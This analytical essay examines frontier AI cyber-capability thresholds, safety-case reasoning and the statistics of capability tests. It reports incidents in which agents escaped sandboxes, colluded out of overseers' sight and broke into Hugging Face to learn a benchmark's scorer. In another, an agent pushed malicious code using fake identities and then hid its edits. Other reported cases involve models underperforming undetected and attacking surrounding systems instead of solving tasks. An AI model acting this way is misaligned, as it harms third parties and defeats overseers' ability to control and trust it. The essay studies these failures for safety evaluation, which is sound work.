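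If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. Remaining more protective than the rival still permits a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of misuse and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45%. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself estimates that risk.

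### Inferring a new model's level from an old one's

Repeating weeks of expert testing for every new version would be expensive. The Frontier Model Forum describes a cheaper method, the relative capability assessment, in which the developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. If the new model shows no meaningful gain, the developer applies the earlier conclusion to it.

OpenAI's framework has a similar rule. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High level, the resulting model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

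Inferring a model's level by comparing it with another model is safest when the model is weaker than one below the threshold, and so should also be below it, or stronger than Astra, and so should also be Critical. A slightly stronger successor to a model just below the threshold is harder to classify, because the developer needs to know how far below the threshold the old model was, and a definition based on "many hardened systems" doesn't give that distance.

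Small tests make this worse. Suppose the old model solves 10 of 20 tasks and the new one solves 12. If we treat the results as independent, the true difference could be anywhere from 21 percentage points in the old model's favour to 41 points in the new one's. A developer could report "no significant increase" and miss a large one. If both models score 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the comparison can't detect an improvement.

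A model can also improve at one skill while its overall score stays the same. Fine-tuning might make it much better at escaping browser sandboxes and slightly worse at cryptography puzzles, and an average would hide the more important improvement in sandbox escapes. The comparison is valid only if the tests cover the abilities that an attack needs most.

Finally, the earlier conclusion may no longer be true of the old model. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a new scaffold lets last year's model exploit hardened browsers, last year's conclusion is out of date and shouldn't be applied to a new model of equal capability. A developer can reduce this problem by periodically retesting the old model with current tools, and by comparing each release with the last fully tested model rather than its immediate predecessor.

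### Arguing that a model can't do the harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which claims that a model couldn't cause the harm even if its safeguards failed. For hacking, it has roughly these steps:

1. List the ways in which the model could cause severe damage.
2. For each, choose tasks that an attacker would have to complete, or easier tasks that stand in for them.
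3. Test the model on those tasks with refusals switched off and the best available tools.
4. Conclude from its failures that it couldn't carry out the attacks.

OpenAI relied on this kind of argument until recently. In April 2025, it wrote that, according to its evaluations, even its most advanced models weren't capable enough without safeguards to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. Once it treated a model as High for hacking, it had to argue that its safeguards would work, which is harder because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

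Defences affect the argument through the choice of tasks. A model that can't break into a hardened browser may easily break into a hospital's old server. Failure against hardened targets therefore supports only the claim that the model can't cause disasters that require defeating such targets, not that it is harmless.

Repeated failure is also weaker evidence of inability than it looks. A model that fails all of 20 independent tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, which would let an attacker with a thousand possible targets breach many of them. Easier stand-in tasks help, because a model that fails the easy version will probably fail the real one too.

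OpenAI still uses an inability argument for Astra in biology. It judged that Astra didn't reach the Critical biological level, partly because Astra scored 0.40 at predicting how mutations change a human protein, below OpenAI's provisional mark of 0.60. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited ability at design, which is harder. OpenAI based the mark on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so nobody knows whether a model scoring 0.55 would be less dangerous than one scoring 0.65.

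How evaluators treat refusals can decide the result. On a 60-question biology test with an 80% threshold for the High level, Astra scored 63%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, which would defeat an inability argument that the original score would support. OpenAI used the higher score, which is the safer choice.

A model might also fail on purpose. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform undetected. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra does this unprompted, but an argument that such a model lacks a capability needs evidence that it was trying to succeed.

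### Whether defensive uses should count

Astra found two previously unknown flaws during the V8 test, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers, so the test may have made browsers slightly safer. OpenAI's definition of Critical does not account for this kind of benefit to defenders. But OpenAI justifies its High level partly by saying that automation may upset the balance between attack and defence, and whether it does depends on what both sides gain.

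Whether a threshold should subtract defensive benefits remains an open question. The argument for subtracting them is that a model which helps defenders much more than attackers reduces harm overall, and restricting it would leave more flaws unfixed. But the benefits and the harm fall on different organisations. The model might help a bank with a large security team avoid ten break-ins while ten small clinics each suffer one more. The total number of break-ins would not change, but the clinics would be worse off.

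Developers would also have a reason to overestimate the benefits if these could offset a dangerous capability. It seems better to leave the capability level unchanged and consider defensive uses when deciding who gets access, which is roughly what Daybreak Blue does. An assessment of the restrictions then has to consider the flaws that defenders outside the programme would otherwise have found, as well as the attacks blocked.

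### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in provides a check on laboratory results, because nobody had set up Hugging Face's systems as a test.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of exploit-building tasks. They escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the company more than a day later. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

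According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and reporting by Fortune, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Hugging Face's defences failed to keep the agents out, but the company knew about the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its agents.

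Weaknesses in OpenAI's own defences contributed to the incident. The company says its monitoring had concentrated on frontier training runs and internal use, and hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. Afterwards, it suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools, then restored them one at a time under tighter controls.

OpenAI also tested its expanded monitoring on recorded activity from the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff could have stopped the attack even if they had taken several hours to respond.

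A replay is an easy test, however, because the people who built the monitoring already knew what had gone wrong. A separate incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The barrier had failed again, but this time the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. By November, OpenAI had decided that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone and that frontier training should have no live internet access.

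OpenAI also built a test in which a model facing a very difficult task could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, according to the 1 September announcement. OpenAI's launch post two days later gave 48% as the rate at which the model went beyond its authorised target. Astra's rate was zero in both documents. That is encouraging, but OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

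#### What the intrusion implies for the threshold

Astra wasn't involved in the attack, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical, so a system outside that level could already break into a real company. This is consistent with the framework, because a High model may be able to attack "reasonably hardened" targets, and the public record doesn't show whether Hugging Face was hardened in the sense used to define Critical.

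It does expose a weakness in how the levels trigger protections. At High, OpenAI required safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal deployment. But the agents did their damage during an evaluation meant to measure their capabilities, and protections that take effect only after testing can't prevent harm during the test.

### A maintainer who refused the code

Two weeks later, AISI had a similar problem with a better outcome. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve challenges on cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

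In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it couldn't do damage.

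Agents also left messages and accounts on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and later agents found and reused them. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped the runs within an hour.

The defences that worked were ordinary ones, such as reviewing code before accepting it and opening suspicious files in isolation. AISI's ranges had no equivalent of a suspicious maintainer, so an agent there could never fail for this reason. AISI says that in several cases these defences succeeded by a narrow margin and depended on a person's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A maintainer who reviews hundreds of changes a month won't catch every malicious one.

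AISI's figures give some idea of how often agents misbehaved under these conditions. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. These aren't reliable rates for the models in general, because some tasks contained errors that made them seem impossible to solve within the rules, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

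### Why these cases don't give a success rate

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that AI agents can break into a working company, and the rejected code shows that a human check can stop them. But we can't calculate how often attacks succeed without knowing how many there were and what counts as an attack.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The success rate was 0.14% if each made a separate attempt and one got in, or 100% if they made a single joint attempt. They shared information, so they clearly weren't independent, but they probably tried many approaches that failed. Neither rate measures the chance of success against other companies, whose defences might have been much better or much worse.

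The 19 actions in AISI's tests have the same problem. Even if all 19 had been independent attacks and had failed, the true success rate could have been as high as 15%. Most were part of one connected series of actions by a single agent, so they are weaker evidence than 19 independent failures would be.

Public cases are also a biased sample. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 attacks on companies in a year and 20 succeed (these figures are also invented). If half of the successful attacks become public but only 1% of the failures do, people will hear of about 10 successes and 10 failures. Attacks will appear to succeed half the time when the true rate is 2%. Public cases can also understate the success rate, because companies can't report intrusions they never notice.

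Evaluators with complete logs are better placed because they can count every run, including those in which nothing happened. They would still need to know how the targets were defended and whether anyone was watching. AISI could count its 122 runs, but the maintainer who refused the code had never agreed to be part of the test, and no evaluator could ethically repeat the test on a hundred other maintainers without their consent.
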